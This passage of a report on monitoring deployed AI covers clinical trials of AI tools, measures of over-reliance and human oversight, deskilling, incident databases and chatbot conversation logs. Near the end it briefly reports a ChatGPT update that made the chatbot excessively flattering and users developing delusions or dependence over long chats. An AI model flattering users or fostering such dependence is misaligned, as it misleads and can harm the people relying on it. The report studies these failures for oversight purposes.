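The tool probably had some influence on the comparison group too. Clinicians in both groups shared clinics and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access. Penda had also introduced an earlier version in 2024, which clinicians used in about 60% of visits. In the first study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the errors that triggered these alerts. If clinicians in the later trial's comparison group had learned in a similar way from the earlier version, the trial would understate the tool's total effect.

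The trial found one practical benefit. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, compared with four cents to run the model. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, and the four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them do so. An analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports clearer later results, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0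 without, and had 44% less reading to do with AI.

Finding more cancers helps only if earlier treatment improves women's lives, and some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancer*, a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to almost a fifth higher.

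The trial aimed to show that AI was *non-inferior*, meaning that it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, since 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. This is good evidence that screening can use much less of radiologists' time without a large loss of safety. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". Confirming a 12% reduction with 80% power would take about 590,000 women in each group.

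Gommers and colleagues also found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It therefore rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if no woman avoids an interval cancer. With 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening and interval cancers unchanged at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

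With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round or never. The European panel sees a real benefit because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether the women live longer.

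### Medical scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* describes 263 clinicians at six American health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the scribe. Clinicians may have signed up during an unusually bad month, for example, or enjoyed trying something new.

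Randomised trials support part of this result. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviews 13 studies of scribes, including a trial in which Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians with either scribe reported a significantly lower workload.

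The evidence on time is much weaker. When the reviewers pooled studies of documentation time, the average favoured scribes, but the confidence interval ranged from a large saving to a moderate increase. For burnout, the range of effects that a new study might find included no effect. Physicians also know whether they have a scribe, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations. A health system that buys scribes so that its doctors can see more patients should measure time and appointments directly, because a doctor can feel less burdened without finishing earlier.

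## How can monitoring show whether people accept the system and rely on it wisely?

A doctor who feels less burdened with an AI scribe may still sign notes that contain mistakes. Surveys and usage figures can show whether people like a system, but an organisation has to check the system's output to learn whether they should trust it. To find out whether people rely on it wisely, the organisation has to look at what they did when the system was right and when it was wrong.

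### Measuring trust and trustworthiness separately

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for a user's impression of that property. A measure that combines the two can hide a dangerous change. Suppose users' trust rises from 80% to 90% on a survey scale while the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A dashboard that averaged the two figures would show 87.5% both times, even though people now place more trust in a less accurate system.

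Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it. For example, managers at a benefits office might call fraud-detection software trustworthy if it finds a lot of fraud, while claimants might care more about how often it flags honest people. The office can measure both, so it doesn't have to use the managers' definition alone.

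### People who cannot opt out

A system often has different effects on the staff who accept it than on the people subject to it. Software that selects benefit claims for checking may save a caseworker an hour and delay a claimant's money by a month. A survey of caseworkers would record only the time saved. The claimant may not know that the software exists and probably cannot refuse it without giving up the benefit.

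Patients sometimes have a choice about whether AI is used in their care. In the University of Chicago pilot described in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians volunteered to use a scribe and obtained each patient's consent before recording. A hospital that asks for consent can count refusals, but the count may understate how many patients object, since some will agree only to avoid awkwardness with their doctor.

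To learn what affected people think, an organisation has to ask them directly, including those whose claims it refused. It should choose whom to ask at random, because people who come forward may have unusually strong views.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Use and abandonment | Who starts using the system and who stops | Dislike among people who have to use it |
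| Override rate | How often users reject the AI's answer | Whether the rejected answers were wrong |
| Time spent checking | Answers that users accept almost at once | Whether a fast user is expert or careless |
| Repeated surveys | Changes in attitudes | The views of people who left or did not reply |
| Interviews | Users' reasons and workarounds | How common these are |
| Appeals and opt-outs | Objections from affected people | Objections from people who did not know how to object |

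Satisfaction can appear to rise only because unhappy users leave. Suppose 100 clinicians try an AI scribe, and 60 would rate it 8 out of 10 and 40 would rate it 3. The first survey averages 6. If the 40 then stop using the scribe and the second survey covers only current users, the average rises to 8 although nobody has changed their mind. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* describes a survey with this weakness, because it covered only "fully onboarded" professionals. An organisation can avoid the problem by also surveying people who stopped using the system.

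Survey results are similarly uncertain when many people don't reply. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that only 46.7% of patients returned a questionnaire about their examination. At that response rate, if 80% of the people who replied were satisfied, the share among all patients could be from 37% to 91%, depending on what the others think.

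The time users spend checking the AI's answers is also hard to interpret. A nurse who dismisses an alert in two seconds may have just examined the patient, or may not have read the alert. It is more useful to compare the time users spend on the AI's wrong answers with the time they spend on its right ones. If the two are the same, users probably aren't noticing which answers need more thought.

Interviews can explain such figures. Clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described how billing rules and productivity incentives shaped their review of AI-generated notes. An edit log would show that these clinicians changed little in their notes, but not that they were short of time. Some also said their hospital's trial had ended before they could assess the tools properly.

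Appeals can fall even when decisions haven't improved. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claims each year. In the first year 40 of these claimants appeal, but after the office moves its appeal form online only 15 do. The office could check whether its decisions had improved by re-examining a random sample of refusals, whether or not the claimants appealed. Similarly, a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people accept the system if few know they can opt out or if they would lose the service by doing so. Complaints have similar gaps, which the next section covers.

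### Reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The override rate is easy to collect, but it can be the same for users who rely on an AI wisely and for users who accept or reject its answers without considering them. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and users accept 90 of its answers. They may have rejected exactly the ten wrong ones, or they may have chosen which 90 to accept at random.

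| | Users reject exactly the wrong answers | Users accept at random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

*Over-reliance* means acting on the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The users who accept answers at random accept 9 of the 10 wrong answers and reject 9 of the 90 right ones. The users who reject all the wrong answers and no others neither over-rely nor under-rely.

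The final result also depends on what users do after they reject an answer. If the random users replace their ten rejected answers with their own, and 70% of those are right, they end up with 88 correct answers, compared with 90 if they had accepted everything.

A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. The AI may have improved, or users may have stopped checking it. In the FAMOS work, agreement with the AI rose at one hospital, and the rise was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

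Partial data can still show the minimum number of times people ignored good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged about 80 of the 1,000 red alerts to be poor, and clinicians ignored about 230. Even if those 230 included every poor alert, clinicians must have ignored at least about 150 good ones.

Measuring over-reliance precisely takes many cases because it can occur only when the AI is wrong. If users accept about half of the AI's wrong answers, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 wrong answers. To find that many, experts would have to check about 960 randomly chosen cases if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, or about 9,600 if it is wrong 1% of the time. A hospital could instead insert known errors into a training exercise, but staff who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully.

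The experts should give their own answers before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may accept the same wrong answers as the users, and the hospital would record these errors as successes.

### Human oversight as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a *signal detection* task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among cases that are mostly fine. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to reject an answer.

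A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong answers the overseer rejects, and F is the share of right answers the overseer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The users who accept at random reject 10% of both wrong and right answers, which gives a d′ of 0. An overseer who rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.1.

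This measure can show when an intervention makes people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a banner reminds the random users that AI makes mistakes, and they start rejecting 30% of all answers. They now accept 7 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 9, but they also reject 27 right answers instead of 9, so their d′ is still 0. This may be worthwhile if a wrong answer could kill someone and a second check takes a minute.

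According to Gaube and colleagues, to notice an error, an overseer has to receive the relevant information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To correct the error, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable intervention has to exist.

In *AI and the Clinical Note*, Yazdany gives an example in which a clinician and patient decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". The clinician has the information needed to catch the error if the conversation is still fresh, but perhaps not when reviewing the note at the end of a long day. The clinician also has to notice two words in a long note and realise that they contradict the decision. To correct them, the clinician needs access to the note and enough time before the next patient.

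Failures at each step add up. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. The overseer receives the information needed to spot 80 of them, notices that information for 56, interprets it correctly for 45 and can act on 40. The other 60 errors get through. More attentive staff could catch some of these, but not the 20 for which the information never arrived. An organisation that records the step at which each error got through can tell whether it needs a better display, more training or more staff.

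Some problems show up only across many cases. A caseworker who reviews one decision to check a claimant may see nothing odd, even if the software selects people from one district twice as often as it should. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned.

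They also warn that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Poorly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for harm they had no means to prevent. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* often lacked the resources for monitoring. The study recommends a named AI lead whose job plan includes time for the work.

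### When performance falls and trust does not

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tracks a user's trust alongside the system's trustworthiness. Fifteen participants used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps. An observer sometimes planted flaws in the chatbot's answers without telling the participants.

The system estimated each participant's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. About 85% of the weight came from whether the participant accepted the answer, and the rest came from the participant's ratings. The system estimated trustworthiness on the same scale, using the observer's scores for planted flaws and corrections. It then subtracted trustworthiness from trust and reported over-trust if the difference exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

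In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the trustworthiness estimate from 0.730 to 0.492, but the trust estimate stayed at 0.876 until the next step, when it fell to 0.650. The delay arose because the observer scored the flaw before the participant had seen the answer. Even after Ding and colleagues allowed for this delay, the trust estimate did not change in 16 of 25 cases where performance had got worse.

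The participants may have missed these flaws, or noticed them but not minded. Several said they would tolerate an incomplete answer to an open-ended question but not a wrong calculation. The trust scale may also have been too coarse to detect mild doubts.

A warning to check the output carefully made little difference. When participants over-trusted the chatbot and saw only this warning, the estimate of their trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but largely because of the scoring. The observer counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so the gap could close without the participant becoming more careful.

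The two scales are also hard to compare. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. The system therefore classified all 15 participants as trusting it too little before they had seen any answers. Ding and colleagues chose the scales by judgement and say their findings describe the system rather than its users. The 16 cases are a reason to test whether people notice a decline, but they cannot be used to estimate how often people miss one. Counting the wrong answers that people accept avoids the need to compare scales because it does not require a number for trust.

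### Working without the AI

People may also change how they work when the AI is off. *Deskilling* is a loss of ability through reliance on a machine. The best-known medical evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Colonoscopy quality is often measured by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

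*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

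| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less focused and motivated when they work without it.

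Other explanations are plausible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

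The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted only for recorded differences, and Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that others probably remained. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

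The detection rate with AI supports this caution because it was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would lower detection on days with and without AI. Deskilling could also produce this pattern if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, so these figures cannot show whether deskilling caused the decline.

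If deskilling did occur, it would also distort the comparisons in the previous section. A centre comparing days with and without AI would find that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but some of that gain would exist only because doctors had become worse at working without it.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's share differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use.

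These results do not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced endoscopists were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian researchers tested people after AI use had ended, so they could have missed a temporary effect that occurs while doctors switch between working with and without it.

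*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) examined that situation at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

Before a hospital introduces an AI that helps doctors detect adenomas, it can measure their unassisted performance for several months. It can then keep the AI off for a random selection of sessions and record inspection times and patients' characteristics. If unassisted detection has fallen because doctors hurry, reminders or longer appointments may be enough. If doctors have lost the ability to recognise adenomas, they will need practice without the AI.

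### UCSF's measures for AI scribes

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tries to track many of these effects together through its Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC). Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, says it covers use, workflow, automation bias, deskilling, staff and patient experience, and usefulness and impact.

UCSF first developed measures for its AI scribes. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, staff collected possible measures from published studies and sorted them by subject. A panel of AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each one from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility, and could add others. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward. Smaller groups decided which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse them, and the full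 panel approved the final set. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) reports that the pilot produced 14 measure concepts covering fairness, robustness, workflow, value and the experience of clinicians.

The feasibility requirement makes it more likely that staff will collect the data, but it also excludes a measure that scores 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility. A measure of over-reliance could easily be excluded this way, because it requires someone to compare signed notes with what people said in the consultation. Patients' experience is one of IMPACC's subjects, but UCSF's list of panel members does not mention patients, and a panel of professionals may not know which questions matter most to them.

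After choosing its measures, a hospital needs to decide which results should cause concern. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* advises organisations to set thresholds for AI scribes from their own baseline and revisit them as patients and patterns of use change. For example, a threshold for edits per note may suit short follow-up visits but not first consultations, where a scribe has more chances to make errors.

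Individual clinicians can do a simpler check by writing their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the scribe's draft, as *Beyond Time Saved* suggests. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 18% of 356 drafts left something out by accident, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, a clinician who compared one note in 20 would find a serious error about once every 375 notes drafted. Pooling results from many clinicians would reveal a pattern sooner.

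This comparison measures the scribe's errors but not whether clinicians catch them. To measure that, the hospital also needs to keep the original drafts and check whether the errors remain in the signed notes. Counting edits is a poor substitute, because a clinician may rewrite several sentences for style and leave the mistaken "Continue tacrolimus" in place.

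## What can reports, incident databases and usage logs reveal?

A hospital that compares an AI scribe's drafts with the signed notes finds only the kinds of error it has decided to look for. People who use a system, or are affected by its decisions, sometimes notice problems that nobody planned to measure. Organisations can learn about these problems from people's reports, public databases of AI incidents, and chatbot companies' records of user conversations. These sources are useful for showing that a problem exists, but much worse for estimating how common it is.

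### Waiting for reports or looking for harm

*Passive reporting* means waiting for people to describe a problem. In *active surveillance*, an organisation chooses a group of people or cases and checks all of them, or a random sample, for harm. A hospital collects passive reports if it adds a "report an error" button to its AI scribe, and does active surveillance if its staff check a random one in 20 notes against recordings. The random check gives an error rate because the hospital knows how many notes it examined. The button costs less and covers every consultation, so it can reveal errors too rare to appear in the sample.

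*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how few people press such a button. It analyses the comments that physicians left in a scribe app at a large American hospital system. The physicians used the app in 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never sent a comment, and one sent 151.

After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 390 remained. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, and most of these seem to come from one specialist who commented often. They are evidence of errors in that specialist's notes, but not evidence that the scribe does worse in sleep clinics than elsewhere.

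In the pilot described in the previous section, 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm. At that rate, about 2,700 of the drafts at this hospital system would have contained one, far more than the 390 comments, many of which were about wording or layout. The true rate here may have been different, but the gap suggests that most serious errors went unreported. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians can correct a mistake without telling anyone.

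Whether people report a problem depends partly on time, awareness and publicity. Reporting takes time, so a busy nurse may report a wrong dose but not a wrong date. People cannot use a reporting channel they have never heard of, and a claimant whose benefit stops may not know that software was involved. After a newspaper describes a fault, people who had ignored it may recognise it and complain, so reports can rise even if the system has not changed. Some people also send false reports to damage a company or get a decision changed.

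Even honest and complete reports don't include the total amount of use, the *denominator* needed to calculate a rate. Ten reports in a month could come from 1,000 consultations or from a million.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose making individual reports more useful by pooling them in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. An organisation would collect people's reports about one system over time and act when a pattern met a certain condition. They know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

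The organisation first decides who can report. This can include people other than users, such as the family of someone who talks to a chatbot every night, or patients whose consultations an AI scribe records. Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also withhold embarrassing findings. A hospital can change how its staff use a scribe and pressure the supplier. A charity or regulator can use publicity or the law, but may know little about the system beyond what people report.

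Next, staff pool the reports. If people write in their own words, software can group similar comments, as it did in the scribe study, and staff can read each group to see what its comments have in common. If the form asks for age, sex or district, staff can also check whether some kinds of people report more than others.

Finally, the organisation needs a rule for when to act. Without one, it may answer every complaint and still miss a pattern across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. US health officials, by contrast, search the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

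In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use reports to find groups that a system harms more than others. They compare each group's share of reports with its share of users. For example, they might flag a group if its share of reports is more than twice its share of users. Because they check many groups after every report, they set a stricter threshold to keep the risk of ever wrongly flagging any group below a chosen level.

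Dai and colleagues tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. When they ran the test on the reports in order of arrival, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, or between 22 February and 20 April, depending on the settings. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew the answer and used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect that condition.

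A large share of reports can mean that a group suffers more harm, or that it reports more of the harm it suffers. The two combine as follows:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number per case.

Suppose disabled people make up 10% of the claimants whose benefits are checked by software, but 30% of the people who complain about it. Their share of complaints is then three times their share of claimants. If they file at most twice as many complaints per case of harm as the average claimant, their risk of harm is at least 1.5 times the average. If they file three times as many, perhaps because a charity helps them complain, their risk may be no higher than average.

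The office cannot tell from the complaints which is true. It would have to contact a random sample of claimants, find out who had been harmed, and ask those people whether they had complained.

### A ratio of four

Outsiders often do not know how many people use a system or who those people are. They can still compare the mix of reports about one system with the mix about others. Drug regulators do this to find side effects and call it *disproportionality analysis*. Suppose a database holds these reports about AI systems.

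| | Harm X | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Harm X makes up 20% of the reports about System A and 5% of the reports about the others:

(20/100) / (50/1,000) = 0.20/0.05 = 4

System A has 20 reports of harm X. It would have 5 if harm X made up the same share of its reports as it does for the other systems. The ratio of the two shares is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 6.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a good reason to read the 20 reports, remove duplicates, and ask the developer whether anything has changed.

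The ratio does not measure how often System A causes harm X. Suppose a million people use System A and a million use the other systems combined. Then 20 of System A's users reported harm X, compared with 50 users of the other systems. System A's ratio is high because its users report so few other problems, and it may be the safer choice even for harm X.

Publicity can also produce a high ratio. If a news story prompted 15 of the 20 reports of harm X, then without the story, harm X would have made up 5 of 85 reports, and the ratio would have been about 1.2.

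A ratio near 1 can be just as misleading. If every chatbot made some of its users dependent, dependence might make up the same share of reports for each one, and none would stand out. To measure how common a harm is, analysts need active surveillance, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

### Three collections of incidents

Public incident databases depend on an even longer chain of events than report forms do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and keep a record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

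Cases are lost at each of the six steps between a harm and a database entry, and these losses compound. If half of all cases get through each step, 1,000 cases produce about 16 entries, compared with about 262 if 80% get through. Two equally common harms could therefore differ more than sixteenfold in their number of entries. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media is likely to be recorded, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes is unlikely to be, particularly if they live in a country with little English-language news.

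The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news stories for human editors to check. It covers alleged harms and near misses, and its entry numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database earlier that year, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. What these contributors read, and in which languages, therefore affects what the database contains.

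One recent entry concerns an AI scribe that added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record. The case is in the database because a broadcaster covered it. If a patient asks a clinic to correct a similar mistake, the database's contributors will probably never hear of it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups stories about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (in which harm occurred), hazards (in which harm could plausibly have occurred) and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the news stories and says they probably cover only some incidents.

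Automation makes the collection much larger. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, compared with 1,460 incidents in the volunteers' database. Automation also produces duplicates. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat coverage of a court hearing months later as a separate event.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The number of matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

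News coverage also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), growing public interest in AI brings more reports into the volunteers' database, but journalists may stop covering familiar kinds of failure as AI becomes routine. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could simply be because journalists are writing more about new products and investments.

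ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, collects reports directly from health care workers through its Problem Reporting Network, which it has run for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded the network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. It has since announced plans to track AI devices with the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Reporting is free and confidential. Clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

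| Collection | Where entries come from | Who checks them | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly using news stories | Human editors | Harms that its contributors never read about |
| OECD monitor | An automatic search of the news | Language models | Harms that never make the news |
| ECRI's network | Clinicians and health organisations | Clinical and engineering experts | Errors that staff do not recognise or report |

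ECRI's approach can catch a near miss that no journalist would cover, and investigators can ask whoever submitted the report for details. But staff still have to notice that something went wrong. In a survey that ECRI published with the expansion, 31% of 124 respondents said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

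Those percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they do not give an error rate. A respondent who saw one mistake in 10,000 notes counts the same as one who saw a mistake every day. Most respondents were managers in quality, safety, risk or compliance, who may hear only about errors that staff have reported. ECRI did not publish how it chose whom to survey or what share replied. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful figure, because people cannot report errors they do not recognise.

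Staff may also recognise an error but not report it. ECRI ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. A nurse who accepted a wrong AI recommendation may expect to be blamed. Confidentiality protects the nurse only if colleagues cannot guess who sent the report.

### What conversation logs can show

Evaluators can judge a hospital alert against its purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended outcome. One person uses it to fix a spreadsheet and another to talk about a divorce, so a two-hour conversation could be a success for a programmer and a bad sign for a lonely teenager.

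Incident reports can also miss gradual harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. All the information about those incidents comes from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies, so none of it is a child's own account.

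Users' posts on social media sometimes fill the gap. In April 2025 they helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering (discussed in the next section). That fault affected many users at once and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit posts from around the same time about people who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation. Those posts led to magazine features but, as far as Dai and colleagues could tell, no comparable public response from the company. This problem was probably harder to fix, and long individual stories may also have been less persuasive than thousands of similar complaints.

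Chatbot companies can analyse conversations directly instead of relying on complaints. Anthropic's system, Clio, is meant to show how people use its chatbot Claude without staff having to read private chats. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones with *k-means clustering*, which puts each item in the group whose average is closest. Claude then gives each group a title and description, and the system removes groups that involve too few people. Analysts might see what share of conversations concerned disputes with landlords, but not which users had those conversations.

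Because nobody has to choose the topics beforehand, this method can uncover uses the company did not expect. But the privacy protection also hides rare problems. If analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 people, a dangerous pattern that affected 300 people would not appear.

The conversations are also incomplete evidence of what people want and what happens to them. A worried parent, a novelist and a person planning suicide may all ask the same question about how much of a medicine is dangerous. The log does not show whether the user followed the answer, called a friend or lost a job the next day. If the user never returns, the company usually cannot tell whether they recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

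A company's logs also cover only its own service. People can download *open-weight* models and run them on their own computers, so the developers receive no record of those conversations. If stricter safeguards drove some users to such models, the company's logs would show fewer dangerous conversations even if the total had not changed.

Outsiders have even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep their incident reports private, nobody else can analyse the causes or hold the developers to account.

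### Estimating how many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

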